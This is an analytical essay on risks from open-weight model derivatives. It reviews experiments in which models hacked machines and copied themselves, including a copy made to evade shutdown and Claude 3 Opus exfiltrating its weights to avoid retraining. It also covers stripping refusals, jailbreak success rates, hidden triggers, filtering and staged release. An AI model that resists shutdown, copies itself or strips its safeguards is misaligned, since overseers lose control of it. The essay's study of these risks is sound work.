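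In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still selective breeding. Farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a central programme. He thinks that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that a single selfish type of model would take over. Someone who breeds models for hacking may do serious harm, but the harm comes from that person's intentions.

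He also argues that a Darwinian account of deception would need deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He says the opposite happens now, because AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models.

Boudry's point about varied tastes is persuasive for traits that people choose, but less so for hidden ones, because people who want very different things from a model may all miss the same trigger. His point about retraining is true of companies such as OpenAI, but it offers little reassurance about a derivative that its maker no longer updates.

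In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that deception could give AI systems leverage over people and help them replicate on their own. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

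Boudry continues the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, noting that breeders selected animals by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. But a dog can't behave perfectly until a particular date and then turn on its owner, as a model with a hidden trigger can. Boudry also objects that excessive precaution can itself do harm. He says, for example, that opposition to nuclear energy led to many deaths from fossil fuel pollution.

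He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future reproduction doesn't depend on it, but this is too strong for derivatives. People choose which derivatives to copy partly by how much they like the models' answers, so a tendency to give pleasing but false answers could affect how often a derivative is copied. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and it wouldn't mean that the model wants to survive.

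Producing derivatives today is closer to decentralised breeding than to evolution in the wild. A person, or a script that a person set up, makes nearly every copy, and people deliberately add the most common dangerous trait. But much of the breeding is careless. One account uncensored almost one model family a day, which leaves little time to examine how each result behaves. Boudry describes these conditions correctly, but Müller and colleagues are right that they give little protection against traits the breeders can't see.

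Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into something measurable. They propose checking AI deployments for five properties. Ordinary derivatives, taken as a population, have some of them:

| Property | Ordinary derivatives today |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new instances | No, people and their scripts make the copies |
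| Traits that persist from one version to the next | Yes, in weights and adapters |
| Ways of producing variation | Yes, through fine-tuning and merging |
| Selection pressures | Yes, through downloads, ratings and benchmarks |
| Access to tools, browsers or cloud resources | Only if the user provides it |

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agentic systems to record each system's lineage, including its adapters and merges. Agents could not acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to run agents in sandboxes, log their riskier actions independently, test that they can be shut down, and keep the ability to revoke each variant. Rana and Singh don't say how much selection pressure or variation would be too much.

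Records of a model's lineage would make hidden triggers easier to find, but anonymous makers would have little reason to keep such records, and nobody can revoke a copy on someone else's computer. Hosting platforms could ask for the records when people upload models, which would at least cover the copies that are easiest to find.

Autonomous replication is the property that derivatives most clearly lack. If models could copy themselves and keep running without human help, people would no longer decide which ones survived, and the comparison with dog breeding would no longer hold. Despite his doubts, Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that governments should ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

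## Could open models sustain themselves without human supervision?

Open models probably can't sustain themselves without human supervision yet. In laboratory tests, open-weight models have broken into other computers and installed working copies of themselves. But researchers told them to do it, chose easy targets and supplied hardware powerful enough to run the copies. The open model that spreads most reliably across a network is far too large for ordinary devices, and models that fit on those devices still make too many mistakes.

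### Five stages

The argument goes back to 2024, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, described what it called rogue replication. As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise it, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such a model would have to get through five stages:

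1. Obtain a copy of its own weights.
2. Obtain computers that can run them.
3. Earn or steal enough to keep those computers running.
4. Persist when owners, hosting companies or the police try to shut it down.
5. Grow, by making new copies faster than it loses old ones.

A closed model would have to secretly copy its weights out of a well-guarded company, but an AI agent can download an open model's weights as easily as a person can. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were using, though nobody had suggested it.

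Open release does not help with the other four stages. Air and colleagues say that renting a data-centre chip that can run one of their smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour. A copy running all year would have to earn about $9,000 to $18,000 to pay for this, or steal the computing power.

A person could help with any of this. Someone could pay for the first server, give a model destructive instructions and then stop supervising it, much as the developer of ChaosGPT might have done with a better model. A self-sustaining population could therefore start without any model being disposed to escape.

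### Tests of the separate steps

UK AISI's RepliBench tests whether models can obtain resources, get weights out of a secured system, copy them onto new hardware and stay there. In the first round, in 2025, leading models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up lasting copies. Even so, Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten attempts at each task, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

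Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. The tests ran in closed environments, where AISI simulated services such as payment processors when it could.

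The 60% figure also doesn't mean that a model could replicate itself six times out of ten. UK AISI designed the tests to identify models that probably can't replicate because they fail at the separate steps. A model that passes the tests might still fail to put those steps together.

AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them control of a group of servers and put them under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%.

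Closed developers may now give less warning than before if models become able to replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists this ability among those that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

### Have open models already copied themselves?

Researchers at Fudan University claimed that open models had copied themselves by early 2025. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in 50% of its ten trials, and Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90% of its ten. The researchers had given the models tools for operating the computer. In one scenario, they told the model to copy itself and to have the copy do the same. In the other, they set it up to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down.

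*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* required only that a model's copy of itself run on a separate filesystem. The models didn't have to break into anything, find hardware or pay for it. The experiment showed that fairly weak open models could install software without help, which is necessary for surviving in the outside world but far from sufficient.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, set a harder task. The models had to break into a second computer, copy the weights and supporting software onto it, and start a copy that answered questions. The researchers gave them the address of the target, which had one simple vulnerability, no active defences and the right kind of chip. The target also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which few real web applications do.

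| Model | Took control of the target | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. The rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide for uncensored derivatives.

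Breaking in was often the easier part. Opus 4.5 took control of the target every time it agreed to try but seldom got a copy running. So CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 doesn't imply that GLM-5.2 would also succeed 81% of the time. But Air and colleagues think many of the late failures came from running out of working memory or from file transfers that timed out. Better software might fix both, and they had not fine-tuned any model for the task.

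They also launched Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different vulnerability. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This is the best evidence that an open model can repeat the process without a person restarting it, but it was a single demonstration. In a similar set-up on one server, only 2 of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy.

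Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he told the Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. They copied a model in 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But they accept that a model would first have to find computers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, and they think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

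### Anthropic's television boxes

Cheap household devices are much easier to find, and many have poor security. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported several experiments for Anthropic on whether a model could spread through these devices. It concluded that small models might be able to do so within months.

The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's 26-billion-parameter open model Gemma 4 across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Because the researchers divided the model themselves, the test showed only that such devices can run a model, not that a model could spread itself across them.

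In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B set up a small Llama model on eight of nine types of hardware. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that each copy of Qwen left notes for the next, and that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones.

The test of whether a model could spread used eight simulated Android devices, each with an open administration port and no password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server and installed the small Llama model on the devices, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out. It did not copy itself, and the devices could not have held it. No other open model in the test completed the sequence alone. Letting a small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice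 made no difference, because it could not form useful questions.

Anthropic's experiments cover most of the steps, but no single model did all of them on the devices in question. *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success, because the missing passwords made breaking in trivial. The company's commercial stake in closed models doesn't make its measurements wrong.

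Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the researchers call a rough indicator, according to Infobae. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score on general tests and still be worse at tasks with many steps, where one mistake ruins the attempt.

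### How much memory a copy needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the memory used to store each one. At 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression, each parameter takes half a byte. Kimi K3, with a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1.4 terabytes, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Data-centre chips with 80 GB needed to hold it | Time to copy at 100 megabits a second |
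|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 18 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 | 8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (reported) | 1.4 TB | 18 | 31 hours |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. An 8-billion-parameter model would already fill all 4 gigabytes of memory in one of Anthropic's television boxes, leaving none for the operating system.

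A 4-gigabyte file, about the size of a film, could sit on a laptop or pass through a home internet connection unnoticed. By contrast, a running copy of Kimi K3 would occupy at least 18 chips that somebody owns and pays for. Renting them would cost about $45 to $72 an hour, or roughly $400,000 to $630,000 a year, at the prices Air and colleagues give. If the chips were stolen, somebody else couldn't use them for their own work.

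The models that could hide most easily are therefore the least capable. Small models will likely keep improving, but the best model at any given time will probably still be too big to hide well. A self-sustaining population would then be less capable than the best open models as well as the best closed ones. Upgrading would also be difficult, because a better model that needed more memory would fit on fewer of the machines the population had taken over.

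### Copying against clean-up

The same limits affect growth in the number of copies. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulator in which Opus 4.6 creates 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls this figure an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment. Television boxes are plentiful, but Infobae reports that setting up each new copy of Gemma 4 on one would take 71 to 150 hours.

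A population on such devices would grow only if it made copies faster than people removed them. Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, gives some idea of how quickly infections can disappear. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

If each copy makes another every T hours and a share c of copies disappears within 14 days (336 hours), the population after 14 days is 2^(336/T) × (1 − c) times its original size.

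| Share removed in 14 days | A new copy every 71 hours | A new copy every 150 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 times as large | 4.7 times as large |
| 74% | 6.9 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
| 92% | 2.1 times as large | 0.4 times as large |

Quarantine would make the slower population shrink, but the faster one would still double. However, the calculation overstates the model's ability to spread, because it assumes that every attempt to make a copy succeeds and that losing a device means losing only one copy. A copy spread across 15 boxes could stop working when any one of them is unplugged, unless it can find a replacement quickly. Ordinary clean-up would therefore probably be enough at present, but a model that fitted on a single device and copied itself in a day would be much harder to remove.

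Such replicators would also have no central server to switch off. Anthropic wants device makers and internet providers to improve their defences, but also wants people to prepare for a world in which the replicators are permanent.

### Does scarce computing power keep them weak?

Kimwolf, another network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, producing 80,000 tokens a second in total. (At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second for each copy, the total would be nearer 52,000.) The network's output would be at most that of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and just holding a single copy of Kimi K3 takes almost half that many chips.

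A model running on forty chips would lose any long contest with an AI company. One commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* cited a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and others that treats computing power for running models as the only lasting barrier, since states will build or steal powerful models whatever anyone does.

The usual reply is that a model needs very little computing power to write instructions for a weapon. This is a strong reason to worry about misuse, but a weak reason to worry about models that sustain themselves. Someone who wanted such instructions could rent 18 chips and run Kimi K3 for a day for about $1,100 to $1,700, so they would not need a model that runs on other people's televisions.

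A self-sustaining population of models would add more to harms that need many devices but little reasoning. Criminals already use hijacked devices to send spam, spread malware and overwhelm websites with traffic, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes. A model could direct such attacks slowly and still do damage, and arresting its creator wouldn't stop it. Unlike ordinary malware, it could work out how to run on a device its creator had never seen. Such a population could be costly and very hard to get rid of, but the harm would fall well short of a catastrophe unless the attacks disabled essential services for a long time.

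A weak population that found a way to get stronger would be more dangerous. Anthropic warns that future systems could break into data centres and use the processors there, which would remove most of the limits on memory and speed. Its experiments did not demonstrate this. Data centre owners also watch their bills and employ security staff, so a model that could take over many data centres unnoticed would already be a serious danger, even if it couldn't copy itself.

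### What would count as evidence?

A hijacked network that uses an AI model would not be enough. A criminal might still be choosing the targets, paying for servers and repairing the software when it broke. Evidence of a self-sustaining population would have to include most of the following:

- Investigators find the same model running on many machines whose owners never installed it.
- The copies set up further copies over many generations without instructions from anyone.
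- The population pays for its computing power or steals it.
- It keeps going for months after the police arrest the person who launched it, or after investigators cut off that person's access.

Investigators could look for large file transfers, unexplained use of chips and newly installed software for running models. These signs would be clearest on household devices, where there is little reason to run a language model. A copy on a rented server would be harder to recognise, because it would look like any other customer as long as it paid its bills. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against copies running on millions of infected televisions than against a few dozen copies on rented machines.

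Laboratory tests could give an earlier warning. The most useful one would put a small uncensored model on a network with active defences and let it find its own targets and run unsupervised for several weeks. Palisade stopped its test after three copies, and neither Palisade nor Anthropic required the copies to pay for the machines they ran on.

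## Can dangerous capabilities be kept out of a lineage from the start?

Developers can probably keep dangerous biology capabilities out of a lineage to some extent. They can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, and adding it later seems to take much more work than removing refusals. Hacking is harder to leave out because it is so close to ordinary programming. A developer worried about a model's hacking ability mostly has to decide whether and when to release the weights.

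### Which safeguards survive a download

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

Of a developer's safeguards, only safety training is part of the weights. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's screening or monitoring. A developer can publish filters alongside a model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable them. Banning accounts or withdrawing the model doesn't stop people who run their own copies.

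A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but free software can remove them with a single command. Many attackers may not need that software. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests.

Refusals are a weak safeguard because the model still contains the withheld information. A stronger one would have to change what information the model contains.

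### Leaving material out of the training data

Language models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they process trillions of tokens of text. Researchers have found it hard to remove knowledge after that, so filtering happens before pretraining. The developer decides which subjects are dangerous, uses software to find documents about them, and trains the model on the remaining text.

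Even a good filter removes a lot of harmless text and misses some dangerous text. In a hypothetical example, suppose one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous documents but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, the filter removes 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, and misses five dangerous ones. Out of a billion, it misses 5,000.

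Losing even 1% of the data could matter, because the harmless documents removed probably aren't a random sample. A filter aimed at dangerous virology will tend to remove ordinary virology too, so the model may become less useful to people developing vaccines.

Researchers test whether filtering works by training the finished model further on the kind of material the filter removed, as an attacker might. They repeatedly check how well it answers questions on the dangerous subject and count how many training steps it takes to bring the knowledge back. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. They also need to check unrelated abilities, since a filter that ruined the whole model would be useless.

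*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, tested this approach on biological hazards. Casper, who worked on the study, says filtering made the model about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier methods applied after pretraining did. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

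This is a large improvement with little downside, but Casper himself calls it a proof of concept. It makes sense that filtering is harder to undo than refusals, because an attacker has to collect the missing material and train the model on it instead of only changing how the model responds.

### Ways round a filter

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't prevent the model from using information about it supplied later. Someone could paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, as OpenAI did with its altered gpt-oss, and the model could then explain the material and apply it. Filtering therefore protects much better against people who don't know what to look for than against a trained biologist who has the relevant papers. A model without the background knowledge may also misinterpret the material, but that isn't a reliable safeguard.

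An attacker can also put the knowledge back permanently and share the result. Filtering protects later models in a lineage only until someone publishes a derivative that has the missing knowledge.

Casper and colleagues warn that a filtered model might still develop a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless, because models can work out general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. A filter also has to work in many languages. Researchers don't yet know whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. If they do, the 5,000 documents missed in the example might matter more for a large model than for a small one.

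Developers may not discover that filtering has failed until the end of an expensive training run, when the only full remedy could be to start again. OpenAI filtered some biological data for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. They suspect that results depend heavily on the details of the filtering. This is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

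### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific or engineering fields, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. It has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. It may be less durable for the tendencies because a model can learn rudeness or obedience from very few examples, but can't learn a subject like virology that way.

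Filtering pretraining data therefore offers little protection against most of the dangerous dispositions that derivatives might inherit. Even if that data was clean, someone who later alters the model can make it comply with harmful requests, pursue harmful aims or respond to a hidden trigger.

With hacking, the problem is that a programmer who fixes a security flaw needs to understand how someone could exploit it. Removing everything useful to attackers would therefore also remove much of what defenders need. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

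GLM-5.3, which owes all its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, suggests that it would be difficult. Z.ai deliberately trained it to find security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its ability to build attacks grew by more than the company had intended. Z.ai's model card says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It gives these scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
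|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Programming | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Find and confirm known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

These results, which Z.ai reported itself, show that a developer can add a great deal of hacking ability after pretraining by letting a model practise in simulated environments. Filtering the pretraining text wouldn't have stopped that. The results don't show that better programming caused better hacking, because Z.ai trained the model on both. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but the model might still have gained some of the skill from programming practice.

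### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can instead try to protect a model after pretraining. They can try to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights, which is known as unlearning, or train the model so that later harmful training is less effective.

Tamper-resistant training methods have done badly so far. In his November 2025 talk, Casper said that the best could usually withstand only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best, steps" of harmful fine-tuning. That is an expert's summary of the field, not the result of a single experiment, and newer methods may do better. Casper helped develop the main alternative, filtering, but he also works on tamper-resistant training and thinks it can improve.

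Two hundred steps is very little fine-tuning. At 16 examples per step, it covers 3,200 examples, while one pass through a modest dataset of 10,000 examples takes 625 steps. So a defence that fails after 200 steps would probably not survive an ordinary hobbyist's fine-tune, let alone a determined attack.

Step counts are also a rough measure, because an attacker can use larger batches or change the weights more at each step. A model that resists 200 gentle steps might fail after 20 aggressive ones. Comparisons between methods are fair only if researchers try a similar range of attacks on each.

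Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. The realistic aim is to make this too expensive or difficult for most people. That could still stop some amateurs, as long as nobody publishes a model with the safeguards already removed.

### Testing the altered version before release

If neither filtering nor resistant training is reliable, a developer can still alter a copy of its model before release to find out what capabilities an attacker could get from it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the result is bad, the developer can decide not to release the model.

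Few developers seem to test this way. Casper says testing for tampering lags far behind the evidence that tampering works, and that researchers haven't agreed on the best tests. Outside testers can help, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they examined Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. But testers who can use a model only through its developer's servers usually can't alter its weights freely, so they may miss capabilities that fine-tuning would add.

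The developer also needs to decide before testing which results would stop the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result, especially if it has already announced a launch date.

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few trusted partners, then to the public through its own servers, and finally by publishing the weights. This gives it more time to watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it publishes the weights. Another option is a split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Nobody could then run the full model without the developer, but Casper says researchers still have to make such systems secure, efficient and competitive.

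### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai used a short version of staged access for GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments in the meantime.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. He took this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner isn't an independent observer, because Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, but Z.ai did admit to a danger it could have kept quiet about.

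Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that the licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That clause may help Z.ai deal with large cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop a criminal gang from using the model.

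The delay had other weaknesses:

- Z.ai had promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.
- It released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version that Anthropic later used to build a Chrome exploit, while the full model's weights were still pending.
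- The model card includes many benchmark scores but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, so readers of the card can't tell what the company found or fixed.

By 6 September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads of the model in the previous month and 37 compressed versions of it. By then, Z.ai had no realistic way to take the model back.

Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but over such a short period it is poor evidence that the delay worked.

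The delay probably helped mainly by giving defenders time. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in real software, though IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* cautions that this is the company's own count. Some of these flaws can be fixed in two weeks, but many organisations need longer to install the fixes.

### When another developer releases an equal model

An attacker needs only one suitable model. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 forever and another company had published an equally capable model a week later, Z.ai's restraint would have delayed attackers' access to such a model by only a week.

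A developer that delays or withholds a model generally gains time only until it releases the model or someone else releases an equal one, whichever comes first. If someone else will release an equal model in three months, a two-week delay gains two weeks, and withholding the model permanently gains three months. If someone else will release one in a week, both gain one week.

By this measure, Z.ai's delay mattered more for building exploits than for finding flaws. Kimi K3, the leading open model at the time, had already scored 80.0% on CyberGym, close to GLM-5.3's 84.5%, so attackers who only wanted help finding flaws gained little from the new model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2%, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Holding back GLM-5.3 therefore probably delayed that level of exploit-building in open models, but by only two weeks.

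Supporters of delay reply that even temporary restraint is worthwhile because it gives people more time to prepare. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better example than GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. That head start lasted about five months, long enough for many organisations to install fixes, though finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it.

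A company that holds back a model may also lose users to a less careful rival. If the rival's release makes that sacrifice pointless, it will be harder to persuade the company to hold back again. An agreement among the leading developers to test altered versions and respect the same limits would help, but one strong developer outside the agreement could undo much of the benefit.

Filtering biological data has the same weakness, since an attacker can choose a capable model whose developer didn't filter its data. But it may be easier for companies to agree on, because it takes little computing power, doesn't delay a launch, and leaves them free to compete on programming and most other uses. An agreement among a few companies would also cover most derivatives, because most new ones are built from Qwen or Llama.

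Such an agreement would not affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. It could still stop the next generation of base models from providing more information about making a pathogen than those models already do.
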